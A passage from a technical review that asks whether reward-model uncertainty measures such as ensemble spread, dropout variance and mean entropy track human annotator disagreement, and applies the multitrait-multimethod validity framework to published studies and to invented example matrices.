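The first row is also what good training should produce for an evenly divided pair. As with the necklace pair, the best-fitting prediction is the share of votes. If an ensemble is trained on thousands of similar pairs with evenly split votes, every member should learn to predict 0.5. More data would bring the members' predictions closer together, while people stayed just as divided. There is therefore no general reason to expect spread to rise with human disagreement.

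If the ensemble instead had one perfectly trained member per person, each learning only from that person's votes, V_ens would equal τ/4, where τ is persistent disagreement. This follows from the same algebra that separated stable differences between people from each person's own wavering in the analysis of repeated answers. V_ens has no such link to τ in an ordinary ensemble, whose members share one pool of labels.

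Mutual information was designed to ignore label noise. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted a rule for choosing which items to label next. Rules based on total entropy could keep choosing items with inherently noisy labels, where another label adds little information. Subtracting the mean entropy leaves items on which plausible models make confident but conflicting predictions. The same paper extended the method to preferences between two items, and *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) built on this to choose response pairs for labelling. If the method works as intended, a pair whose labels are known to split evenly should score low.

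A large spread doesn't show that people agree either. The predictions in the second row average 0.5, which would be exactly right for an evenly divided pair. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that high mutual information is compatible with a perfect average prediction when several answers are valid. It also proves that no calculation using only a model's predicted distribution can determine how wrong that distribution is. A prediction of 0.5 has no error if people are evenly split, but its largest possible error if they are unanimous. But when only one answer is correct, high entropy or mutual information does imply a large error, which helps explain why these measures work well on factual questions with a single answer.

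### How close scores inflate the spread

Spread on the probability scale can also track split votes for a purely mathematical reason. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) studied simulated robots that learn from human comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Many such systems have people compare the clips on which an ensemble's predicted preferences vary most. The paper shows that, if every score has the same amount of random error, this variance increases as the true rewards of the two clips get closer.

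The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle. An error in the score gap changes the probability by approximately the error times the slope, and the slope is p(1 − p). If the gap has a standard deviation of s across members, then

standard deviation of p ≈ s × p(1 − p)

With s = 0.5, this gives 0.125 at a gap of 0 and 0.023 at a gap of 3. Without the approximation, the values are about 0.118 and 0.026. The members are equally noisy at both gaps, but their probabilities differ about five times as much at a gap of 0.

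The slope p(1 − p) is also the variance of a vote. If a reward model's average gap predicts vote shares well, probability-scale spread will correlate with human disagreement even when the differences between members are only noise. In that case, the spread would add no information about disagreement beyond the average prediction. To test whether spread adds anything, a researcher can compare pairs with the same average gap, or measure the spread of the gap itself. Perturbation sensitivity has the same problem. A rewording that raises the gap by 0.5 moves a prediction from 0.50 to 0.62, but only from 0.95 to 0.97. A rewording that lowers the gap by 0.5 changes the preferred response if the gap started at 0.3, but not if it started at 3.

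Mu and colleagues also found that when people compared clips, their choices matched the true reward less often if the difference in reward was small. Ensemble disagreement might therefore help find pairs that people struggle to judge in this setting. However, such mistakes are different from stable differences in taste.

The proposition assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, which fails when the responses are very similar. Each member gives identical responses the same score, so every member predicts 0.5 and the spread is zero. Spread should be largest when two responses get similar average scores for different reasons, as a long, thorough answer and a short, friendly one might. People may well disagree about such pairs, but having too few of them in the training data would also produce a large spread.

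### Where reward models put the disagreement

*RewardUQ* explicitly assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that a person's choice is a random draw with the Bradley-Terry probability. All aleatoric uncertainty therefore comes from the draw, and uncertainty about the reward is entirely epistemic. If half of all people always prefer the long necklace answer and half always prefer the short one, this model represents them as one population choosing at random between two answers with equal rewards. The spread of the rewards is not supposed to reflect any of that disagreement. Some other reward models also predict a variance for each reward, so variation in the labels can appear there as well as in the draw.

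One method in *RewardUQ*, which isn't one of the three proxies, places a single linear layer on a fixed network and calculates how uncertain the layer's weights are. In the simplified version that the paper tests, this uncertainty depends on the features of the training pairs but not on which response won, so reversing any of the labels would leave it unchanged. This shows that a credible measure of a reward model's uncertainty can contain no information about how people voted.

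AERO, the label-saving method by Singhal and colleagues, uses mean member entropy to filter out ambiguous pairs. With the cut-off of 0.6, it would drop the pair in the first row of the table above and keep the pair in the second. A pipeline that filtered by spread would keep the first pair and drop the second.

Mean entropy is the better choice in theory, but it works only if the members have learned realistic vote shares, which majority labels prevent. If 70% of people prefer A, the majority among five annotators will favour A 84% of the time. A model trained on individual votes should predict 0.70 for such pairs, with an entropy of 0.61, and AERO would drop them. A model trained on majority labels should predict 0.84, with an entropy of 0.44, and AERO would keep them.

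Members' predictions can also be close to 0.5 because the members have learned too little. The labels in AERO's experiments came from a reward model and did not vary, but the filter still removed pairs as ambiguous. It removed the most just after the researchers switched it on, when the ensemble had seen few labels, and settled at 5 to 10 examples per round by about round 30. Singhal and colleagues attribute much of this decline to the members' predictions moving away from 0.5 as labels accumulated. In *RewardUQ*, a smaller model's predictions clustered more closely around 0.5 than a larger one's, so a fixed entropy cut-off would probably flag more pairs when the ensemble is built from small models.

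### The best case for the proxies

A proxy can be useful without measuring disagreement directly if ambiguous pairs are also hard to learn. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) found this overlap in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Ambiguous images were in regions with fewer training examples, so models had less data to learn from. The paper estimates that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45 between uncertainty due to ambiguity and uncertainty due to limited training data.

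Preference data could have the same pattern, and developers sometimes create it by training only on pairs with near-unanimous votes. Contested pairs will then be unfamiliar to the reward model ensemble, and its members' predictions may differ on them. The spread of those predictions would help to find contested pairs, but adding those pairs to the training data would remove the signal without changing how much people disagree.

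The entropy formula can also create a correlation much stronger than the data justify. Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested on ImageNet. One likely reason is that both estimates tend to rise when the leading options have similar scores. A different pair of estimators, each suited to one kind of uncertainty, had a correlation of only 0.15, so the images did not make strong correlations inevitable. If spread correlates with human votes, a researcher should therefore check whether mean entropy predicts the votes just as well.

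Ensemble spread isn't a dependable measure of unfamiliarity either, because the models in an ensemble can all make the same confident prediction on an unfamiliar input. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) trained five models on photographs of objects and animals, then added pictures of house numbers to the test. Total entropy tended to be higher for the unfamiliar pictures, but the part due to disagreement between the models was not systematically higher.

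### Predictions for five causes

The table below gives the expected result on the probability scale when only one cause is present, assuming training on individual votes. "Stable camps" and "random label noise" both mean an even split with plenty of training data. Their rows are the same because one anonymous forced vote per person produces identical labels in both cases. An LLM judge might have learned about the camps from other text, but theory does not predict how that would affect its sensitivity to wording. The last column shows mean member entropy for comparison.

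| Cause | Ensemble spread | Dropout variance | Perturbation sensitivity | Mean member entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable camps | Low | High if opposing features cancel out, otherwise low | High if small shifts in wording move the scores, low if the judge has settled on one reading | High |
| Random label noise | Same as for stable camps | Same as for stable camps | Same as for stable camps | High |
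| Scarce data | High if members guess differently, low if they share a guess | No fixed direction | No fixed direction | High if members are undecided, low if they are overconfident |
| Near-ties | Higher than for clear pairs with the same score noise, but near zero for almost identical responses | Same as for ensemble spread | High, especially when counting changed verdicts | High |
| Odd wording | High if the wording is unfamiliar and members react differently | No fixed direction | High | No fixed direction |

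## The multitrait-multimethod test applied to disagreement proxies

A correlation with human votes isn't enough to show what a proxy measures, because model scores often rise together. Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests, where scores for supposedly different traits often correlated strongly. One solution was to measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations.

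### Traits crossed with methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the score. In 1920, for example, E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which seemed unreasonably high. The raters' general impression of each teacher had probably influenced both ratings. With only one method, a researcher can't tell whether two scores correlate because the traits are related or because the method is the same. The multitrait-multimethod design therefore needs at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

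One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, who rated one another's character and also took a word-association test. This is the part of the matrix for courtesy and honesty:

| | Peers: courtesy | Peers: honesty | Word test: courtesy | Word test: honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers: courtesy | (0.82) | | | |
| Peers: honesty | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Word test: courtesy | **0.13** | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
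| Word test: honesty | 0.06 | **0.12** | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The numbers in parentheses form the reliability diagonal, which shows how consistent each measure is. The bold numbers form the validity diagonal, which shows the correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait. The other correlations are between different traits, measured by the same method (0.74 and 0.27) or by different methods (0.14 and 0.06).

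Campbell and Fiske judge such a matrix by four criteria:

1. **The validity values should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.** This is convergent validity. If it fails, perhaps neither method measures the trait, or only one does. The trait may also not be a single thing, so that each method captures a different tendency.
2. **Each validity value should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method.** If it isn't, the agreement between methods is not specific to the trait.
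3. **Each validity value should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.** If it isn't, the method affects the scores more than the trait does.
4. **The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used.** If courtesy is closer to honesty than to poise in one block, it should be in the others too. Otherwise the apparent relations between traits depend on the procedure.

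The last three of the four criteria concern discriminant validity. The schoolchildren's scores do badly on the first three of the four. The two validity values are only 0.13 and 0.12, both lower than the 0.14 correlation between peer-rated honesty and courtesy on the word test. The peers' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74, so the raters barely distinguished the two traits. The fourth criterion needs at least three traits, because two traits form only one pair, which leaves no pattern to compare.

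The third criterion is hard to meet. Most variables in Campbell and Fiske's made-up example fail it, and they thought this was typical of research on individual differences. They considered the comparisons in the second criterion the most generally relevant evidence. A measure that passes the second criterion but fails the third may still contain some information about its trait, mixed with a large method effect.

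Low reliability can also make a measure fail this test. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared ways to score explanations of a model's behaviour. For this reason, they dropped four unreliable measures before testing the validity of the rest.

### Predicted relations and causes

The matrix is one way to apply a broader idea from Cronbach and Meehl (1955). *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* argues that a theoretical concept gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect it to other concepts and to observable things. Researchers test a measure by checking predictions derived from this network. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures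 anxiety, the scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness but not with career aims.

A proxy for disagreement should rise with human disagreement and not depend on wording. In a nomological network for disagreement, the proxy should also stay about the same when the training set grows, as long as people's views do not change. It should fall if researchers retrain the model on votes from only one of two opposing camps.

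Cronbach and Meehl do not expect one number to settle whether a measure is valid. A prediction can fail because the measure is wrong, the theory is wrong or the experiment was a poor test. They also consider retesting after an experimental intervention more powerful than simply retesting later. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed their advice to quantify construct validity with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

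Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, object that this approach relies on correlations where it should rely on causes. They hold that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives an earlier version of the argument with simple examples. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning, but a device that measures one doesn't measure the other. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, yet bathroom scales don't measure height.

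The simplified linear-layer method in *RewardUQ* produces uncertainty estimates that do not depend on how people voted. These estimates could still correlate with human disagreement, for instance if people disagree most about unusual topics. But under the causal definition, they would not measure disagreement, however strong the correlation.

Borsboom accepts that correlations can be evidence of a cause, and distinguishes validity, a property of a test, from validation, the work of finding out whether a test has it. Despite the objection, the matrix can help with validation because it tests rival explanations of a correlation. In *Primacy of theory?*, Ramminger and Jacobs (2024) also find more common ground than the dispute suggests, since both sides think measurement needs a theory. The two sides differ mainly on whether a researcher can judge validity from the results or needs a causal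 account of the scores first.

Ramminger and Jacobs discuss a third position, Borgstede and Eggert's argument that the real problem in psychology is poorly defined concepts. This is less of a problem for human disagreement than for intelligence or anxiety, because vote splits and persistent disagreement have exact definitions. It is still unknown whether either causes any of the variation in the proxy.

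A proxy that predicts split votes could be useful whatever the reason it predicts them, as long as developers use it on data similar to the data they tested it on. But if the correlation exists only because contested pairs are rare in the training data, it could disappear when a developer adds more of them.

### A fully crossed design for disagreement

Each case here is a pair of responses, whereas each case in the 1934 study was a child. Every method gives each pair one score per trait. The first trait is disagreement between people, and the second is instability or ignorance within one judge, either a person or a model.

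| Method | Disagreement between people | Instability or ignorance within one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | How evenly different people's votes split | How often the same person's answer changes |
| Ensemble | Mean entropy of the members' predictions | Variance across members |
| Dropout | Mean entropy over the passes | Variance across passes |
| Rewording | Mean entropy over the wordings | Variance across wordings |

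The model scores follow the usual division, in which mean entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and variance measures epistemic uncertainty. Pipelines that treat ensemble spread as a sign of disagreement reverse this assignment. A researcher can test that choice with the same matrix by swapping the two columns for each model-based method.

For the human row, a researcher needs repeat answers to isolate persistent disagreement, τ. If the same repeat answers also supply the second human score, the errors in the two scores will be linked, because a person who happens to change an answer raises one score and lowers the other. Separate sets of repeat answers would avoid this.

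The methods should also be as independent as possible. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between "maximally different methods". An ensemble and a dropout model trained on the same labels are quite similar, so the most informative comparisons are between models and people. The people whose votes test the proxy should not be the people whose votes trained it.

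### A worked example

Suppose a study collects human votes and ensemble predictions for the same response pairs. All the numbers in this matrix are invented:

| | Human split | Human flips | Ensemble mean entropy | Ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human split | (0.50) | | | |
| Human flips | 0.25 | (0.40) | | |
| Ensemble mean entropy | **0.35** | 0.28 | (0.95) | |
| Ensemble variance | 0.33 | **0.27** | 0.80 | (0.90) |

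The ensemble's disagreement score, its mean entropy, correlates with the human split at 0.35. This is weak convergence, because the two scores share only about 12% of their variance. Random error in the human votes explains part of the weakness. Correcting for the reliability of both scores raises the correlation to 0.35/√(0.50 × 0.95) = 0.51.

The second criterion compares 0.35 with the correlations that share neither trait nor method. The human split correlates with the ensemble's ignorance score at 0.33, only 0.02 lower than with the disagreement score. With 1,000 response pairs, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.019, so chance could easily account for it. Correcting for reliability raises the two correlations to 0.51 and 0.49, which leaves the difference at 0.02. The ignorance score does worse on its own trait, correlating at 0.27 with human flips compared with 0.33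 with human splits.

The disagreement score clearly fails the third criterion. The two ensemble scores correlate at 0.80, more than twice as strongly as the disagreement score correlates with the human split. Despite their different names, they mostly rank the same pairs as uncertain. Campbell and Fiske's method effect can be estimated by comparing 0.80 with the matching correlation across methods, which is 0.33. Part of that gap comes from the lower reliability of the human scores, but after correcting for this, the correlations are still 0.87 and 0.49.

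Suppose the same study finds that mean entropy from the ensemble correlates at 0.75 with mean entropy from dropout. This strong correlation is closer to evidence of reliability than of convergent validity, because both scores come from models trained on the same labels and both are highest when predictions are near 0.5. It shows that the models produce similar scores, but not that the scores reflect human disagreement.

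The proxy also fails if the columns are swapped so that ensemble variance is the disagreement score. Ensemble variance correlates with the human split at 0.33, but the supposed ignorance score correlates with it at 0.35, so the proxy would fail the second criterion. The ensemble in this example predicts human splits to some extent, but a developer who saw a high score would have little basis for saying that people disagree rather than that the model is uncertain.

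A study that reported only part of the matrix could easily miss this. Campbell and Fiske found that most published studies reported either correlations for one trait across two methods or correlations between several traits measured by one method, but not both. A study that reported only the 0.35 would appear to show modest success, while one that reported only the 0.80 would provide no evidence about people. Most studies of disagreement proxies have also reported only part of the matrix.

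### Other explanations to include

Even a proxy that passed in this design might measure a trait the design left out. Campbell and Fiske point out that a researcher can show a measure is distinct from the other traits in the matrix, but never from every possible trait. For a disagreement proxy, the obvious omitted traits are difficulty, near-ties and response length. Adding at least one of them with its own measures would also make the fourth criterion testable.

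Difficulty matters because a hard question can make both people and models unreliable. On pairs with a known correct answer, researchers can measure difficulty by people's error rate and by the error rate of a separate set of models. To measure near-ties, they can ask people how much better one response is and calculate the difference between the scores a model gives the two responses.

Another invented example shows how much difference a near-tie measure could make. Suppose the closeness of the ensemble's average scores correlates at 0.40 with the human split and at 0.85 with mean entropy. The partial correlation between mean entropy and the human split, which removes what both have in common with closeness, is

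(0.35 − 0.40 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.40²)(1 − 0.85²)) = 0.02

Mean entropy would then add almost nothing to what the average scores already predict, but it could still be related to disagreement. If people are evenly divided, a well-trained model should give the two responses similar scores, so controlling for how close the scores are also removes some information about the split. People's own ratings of how close the responses are would be a better control, because two responses can divide people sharply without anyone finding them close.

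Length can be measured by counting words, so it needs no separate human and model measures. Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning implies that if length were unrelated to disagreement, a correlation of 0.40 between length and the proxy would mean that at least 16% of the proxy's reliable variance was irrelevant. But length may be what divides people over the necklace pair, so the researcher should check how strongly it correlates with the human split before treating it as irrelevant.

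### What a factor model adds

Comparing correlations one by one becomes awkward as the matrix grows. A factor model instead treats every score as a sum of influences:

score = a × trait + b × method + error

The model estimates a and b for each score from all the correlations at once. If the score has a variance of 1 and its three components are uncorrelated, a² is the share of variance due to the trait and b² the share due to the method. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, for example, the trait accounts for 25% of the variance, the method for 64% and error for the remaining 11%. The model also estimates how strongly the traits correlate, correcting for the random error that weakens the raw correlations.

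A small matrix does not contain enough information to estimate the full model. Two traits and three methods give six scores and 15 correlations, but the model has 16 unknowns: six trait weights, six method weights, one correlation between the traits and three between the methods. Using all four methods in the disagreement design gives 28 correlations for 23 unknowns, which is enough in principle.

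Factor models fitted to multitrait-multimethod data may give estimates that do not make sense. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, report that in many applications at least one method factor shows no significant variance or loadings. They suspected that researchers often fit a model that does not match the study design. Some methods are interchangeable, such as raters drawn at random from a pool, while others differ in kind. Annotators from one population are interchangeable, but a group of people and a model ensemble are not, and a factor model for disagreement should reflect that.

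### The matrix applied to language models

An early application showed that human ratings can also fail to discriminate between traits. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analysed ratings of 1,700 summaries written by 17 models. Three experts (the methods) had scored each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance (the traits). Different experts' ratings of coherence correlated at 0.69 to 0.81. But each expert's ratings of coherence and relevance also correlated, at 0.65 to 0.71, although the two are defined as different qualities.

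A factor model with four separate qualities fitted the ratings very well, but the estimated correlation between coherence and relevance was 0.86, so a good fit is not enough to show that raters can tell two traits apart. Xiao and colleagues warn that new metrics trained or tested on these ratings could have the same problem. Disagreement proxies could too, if a study tests them against votes that mix stable differences with wavering.

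They also tested G-Eval, an LLM judge that rates one named quality at a time. With GPT-4, its coherence scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but at 0.75 with both their fluency ratings and their relevance ratings. Its own coherence and relevance scores correlated at 0.90. The difference between 0.65 and 0.75 is weak evidence because these are rank correlations across only 17 models, and reordering seven of the 136 possible pairs of models would account for it. The 0.90 is stronger evidence. Like the 0.80 between the two ensemble scores in the invented matrix, it shows one method producing similar scores for traits that should be distinct.

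In a much larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in the benchmarks developers use to compare models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts did.

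Benchmarks for the same safety concept were often weakly correlated. Benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge correlated about as strongly across the two concepts as within each one. Refusal and over-refusal were an exception. Models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other, as the designers of the over-refusal benchmarks had intended, so the approach can also show that concepts are distinct.

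Desai and colleagues tested for method effects using reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in several formats. They used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched to a label, and free answers scored by an LLM judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between LLM-judge scoring and everything else, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. Format was the stronger predictor both times, but whether concept mattered depended on how they classified the formats.

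This is not a full multitrait-multimethod design because the benchmarks do not cover every concept in every format. The researchers also had to assign many of the concepts themselves because the original descriptions were vague. A weak correlation could mean that two benchmarks measure different but legitimate aspects of safety. General ability may also raise correlations among many benchmarks, and the main analysis did not remove its effect. A disagreement study can control these problems better because it can apply every method to the same response pairs and define its traits in advance. It would still have to account for a tendency for all of a model's uncertainty scores to rise together.

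Desai and colleagues also tested whether individual benchmarks had the right label, using the statistic

mean |ρ| with the alternative concept − mean |ρ| with the current concept

Here ρ is the rank correlation between two benchmarks, and a positive result favours the alternative label. The result for the accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), which favours reasoning as the label. One BBQ item tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

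The same statistic could test whether a disagreement proxy is labelled correctly. A researcher would calculate the proxy's average correlation with human measures of difficulty and subtract its average correlation with human measures of disagreement. Using human measures for both keeps the method constant, so a shared model or training set can't bias the result towards either label. A clearly positive result would mean that the proxy is better described as a measure of difficulty.

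## Correlations with annotator splits in classification tasks

Datasets for classifying emotions, sentiment or hate speech often keep several people's labels for each item, so researchers can compare model uncertainty with human disagreement directly. The correlations are nearly always positive but rarely exceed 0.5. Few studies report the correlations needed to tell whether model uncertainty tracks disagreement itself or something correlated with it.

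### Faces with ten labels each

Ghandeharioun, Eoff and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration*, trained a network to recognise emotions in photographs of faces, each labelled by at least ten people. They ran the network repeatedly with dropout, then used mean entropy to estimate aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They measured human disagreement as the chance that two labels drawn at random for the same photograph would differ.

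Aleatoric uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.301. Epistemic uncertainty correlated with it at −0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero even with about 3,600 photographs. This is a rare check of discriminant validity, and the result meets Campbell and Fiske's second criterion because only the score meant to capture disagreement tracks the human one. The result also counts against using the spread of predictions as a sign of disagreement, because mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty here, is the entropy counterpart of spread.

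The conditions favoured the aleatoric score, because the network trained on the full distribution of labels for each face and so could learn which faces people disagree about. Random error in the human measure can't explain much of the weak correlation. If ten labels gave a reliability of 0.8, correcting for it would raise the correlation to only 0.34.

The third criterion remains untested because the paper does not report the correlation between the two model scores and has no human measure of a second trait, such as how hard a photograph is to make out. The photographs with the highest aleatoric uncertainty included a drawing and a face partly covered by hands, so the score may partly reflect that difficulty. Aleatoric uncertainty also correlated at 0.583 with the distance between the network's predicted distribution and the annotators' distribution, so it tracked the network's error more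 closely than human disagreement. Part of that correlation arises because both quantities are calculated from the same prediction.

Epistemic uncertainty was high for some dark-skinned faces on which nearly all annotators agreed. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to pretraining on photographs of celebrities, most of them white. A filter that used epistemic uncertainty to remove controversial examples would wrongly remove those faces.

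### A correlation matrix for hate speech

A 2021 experiment on the Gab Hate Corpus compared five uncertainty scores with the variance of the human labels. The corpus contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with about three labels each from a pool of 18 annotators.

Two scores came from an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. One was based on its output probability (the softmax score), and the other was its dropout variance. The other three scores came from models that predict each annotator's label separately, and each score was the variance of those predicted labels. The "multi-label" model is one network with an output for each annotator, the "multi-task" model adds a separately trained layer for each annotator, and the "ensemble" is 18 separate models, each trained only on the posts one annotator labelled.

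Of the five scores, the annotator ensemble had the highest correlation with human disagreement. Its members learned from different people, so their variance estimates how those people differ. It resembles the ideal ensemble with one perfectly trained member per person, whose variance would reflect persistent disagreement. A seed ensemble's variance would not, so this result is not evidence for the ensemble spread that reward-model pipelines use.

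The matrix looks roughly like this, without the ensemble:

| | Human disagreement | Multi-task | Multi-label | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | about 0.47 | | | |
| Multi-label | about 0.47 | 0.86 | | |
| Softmax | lower | 0.6–0.7 | 0.6–0.7 | |
| Dropout | lower | 0.53 | 0.6–0.7 | high |

A further model, trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly from the text, also reached 0.47.

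The results meet the first criterion, convergent validity. The other three require a second trait, but the experiment compared every score only with human disagreement. A partial check is possible if dropout variance is treated as a measure of model ignorance, its usual interpretation. The multi-task score then meets the second criterion, because it correlates with human disagreement more strongly than dropout variance does. It fails the third, because it correlates more strongly with dropout variance (0.53) than with human disagreement (about 0.47). The multi-label score fails the third criterion by a wider margin.

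That failure may only reflect how little information three labels provide. The variance of three yes-or-no labels is either 0 or 0.222, so it shows only whether the annotators were unanimous. Correcting for the reliability of this measure would raise the correlation from 0.47 to above 0.53 if the reliability is below 0.79, and to above 0.7 if it is below 0.45. Both are plausible, since the reliability in the earlier hypothetical three-annotator dataset was 0.32. Without a reliability for the human scores, we cannot tell whether the third criterion fails.

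The model scores also form two clusters, one of softmax and dropout and the other of the multi-task and multi-label scores, which correlate at 0.86. The researchers concluded from this correlation that the multi-task and multi-label models both pick up features of the text that cause disagreement. But the two models also share a design and training labels, and either could make their scores similar.

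The most important missing cells are for a second human trait, most obviously how hateful a post is. Annotators can disagree about a post only if at least one of them calls it hateful, and most posts are harmless. Suppose 80% of posts contain no slur and never divide annotators, while the other 20% contain a slur and divide them half the time. The output of a program that only detects slurs would correlate with disagreement at 0.67, even though the program can't distinguish slurs that divide annotators from slurs that everyone condemns.

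The multi-task model's variance shows signs of this pattern. It averaged 0.040 on posts the model correctly classified as harmless, 0.140 on correctly identified hate speech and 0.199 on harmless posts it mistook for hate speech. Variance was high mainly when something in the post looked hateful. It was also higher when the model was wrong (0.170 on average) than when it was right (0.049), so it would also be useful to add a measure of difficulty to the matrix.

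### Seed ensembles trained on majority labels

Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) tested standard ensembles in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. Each ensemble had five copies of one model, all trained on majority labels but with different random starting points and slightly different training lengths. The uncertainty score was the entropy of the average prediction, which reflects both how much the copies' predictions differ and how uncertain each prediction is. The table gives the score's correlation with the entropy of the human labels, averaged over three language models.

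| | Emotions (GoEmotions) | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Hate speech (Gab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Dropout | 0.216 | 0.167 | 0.084 |
| Seed ensemble | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.073 |
| Single model trained on vote shares | 0.375 | 0.290 | 0.375 |

The bottom row shows that noisy human labels are not the main reason for the low correlations. On the hate-speech posts, a model trained on vote shares reached a correlation of 0.375, while the ensemble reached 0.073 against the same noisy labels. Majority voting had removed most of the information about disagreement from the ensemble's training labels.

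Alies and colleagues used a subset of 4,674 posts from the same Gab corpus, balanced so that half were hateful. An ordinary classifier's output probability correlated moderately with disagreement on the full corpus, but the correlation for a single model on this subset is 0.036. Balancing removes most of the bland posts, so a drop would be expected if much of the original correlation came from telling bland posts from inflammatory ones. The smaller training set and the different formula for uncertainty could also have contributed.

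The researchers then used the scores to decide which items were ambiguous, which in these datasets meant nearly every item without a unanimous label. The ensemble was wrong on 41% of items on average, compared with 51% for random flagging. Flagging nothing is a tougher baseline, with error rates of 42.8% on the film reviews and 45.9% on the hate-speech posts. Dropout's error rates were 42.8% and 45.8%, so it was practically useless for this purpose. The ensemble did slightly better, at 39.8% and 42.9%. Its AUROC in a test on the emotion data was 0.61.

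Model scores again correlated more strongly with one another than with human disagreement. On the film reviews, the scores from three methods correlated with one another at 0.50 on average for one of the language models, more than twice the ensemble's correlation with human disagreement.

### When the disputed labels are coin tosses

*Hesitation is defeat?* (Manzo and Ive, 2025) unintentionally tests how each score behaves with random labels. Manzo and Ive trained models to detect from radiology reports whether a patient had fluid in the lungs. The labels came from two rule-based programs, CheXpert and NegBio, which mark each report as positive, negative or uncertain. Disagreement between the programs stood in for disagreement between doctors, so the criterion measure contains no human judgments.

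The models needed yes-or-no labels, so in the main analysis each "uncertain" label was changed to positive or negative at random. This raised the share of reports on which the programs disagreed from about 3.6% to 10.8%. The random assignment therefore caused at least two thirds of the disagreements in the analysis.

| Score | Correlation with disagreement between the programs | Correlation with CheXpert marking a report "uncertain" |
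|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | 0.158 | 0.232 |
| Dropout spread | 0.347 | 0.537 |
| Ensemble entropy | 0.544 | 0.847 |
| Dropout entropy | 0.546 | 0.850 |

Dropout clearly did better than the ensemble on spread, but the two tied on the entropy of the average prediction. Much of this is expected in theory, since random labels should produce high entropy but little spread. The ensemble's spread still had some relation to the uncertain reports, perhaps because the logistic curve magnifies small differences near 0.5.

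The results depended heavily on how the researchers converted the uncertain labels. When they made all of them positive, or all of them negative, the correlations with disagreement between the programs fell to between 0.07 and 0.21. Dropout also lost its advantage, since with all-positive labels, spread correlated at 0.150 for dropout and 0.165 for the ensemble. The study is good evidence that entropy picks up random labels in the training data, but not that dropout is generally the better proxy for human disagreement. Each spread is also a noisy estimate because it came from only ten predictions.

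### Ranking items and matching vote shares

A model can rank items correctly by disagreement but get the vote shares wrong, or the reverse. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two measures. Variance correlation, which the Gab experiment also used, is the correlation between p(1 − p) for the human votes and p(1 − p) for the model's predicted share. Distribution match is the average absolute gap between the predicted and actual shares.

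Predictions with a smaller average error can still rank posts wrongly by disagreement. Suppose 33% of people call one post hateful and 40% call another hateful. Predictions of 40% and 33% are off by 7 points each and rank the posts wrongly, while predictions of 15% and 40% are off by 9 points on average and rank them correctly. Some errors also don't affect variance correlation. A prediction of 80% where the true share is 20% has exactly the right variance but the wrong majority.

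Ni and colleagues obtained predicted shares from language models either by asking what proportion of annotators would choose a label, or by asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Asking for the proportion gave a higher variance correlation in 95% of 120 comparisons. Counting repeated answers is much closer to the three proxies, because it measures how a model's output varies. A stated proportion is a prediction about people, and it can be accurate even when the model's answers are the same every time.

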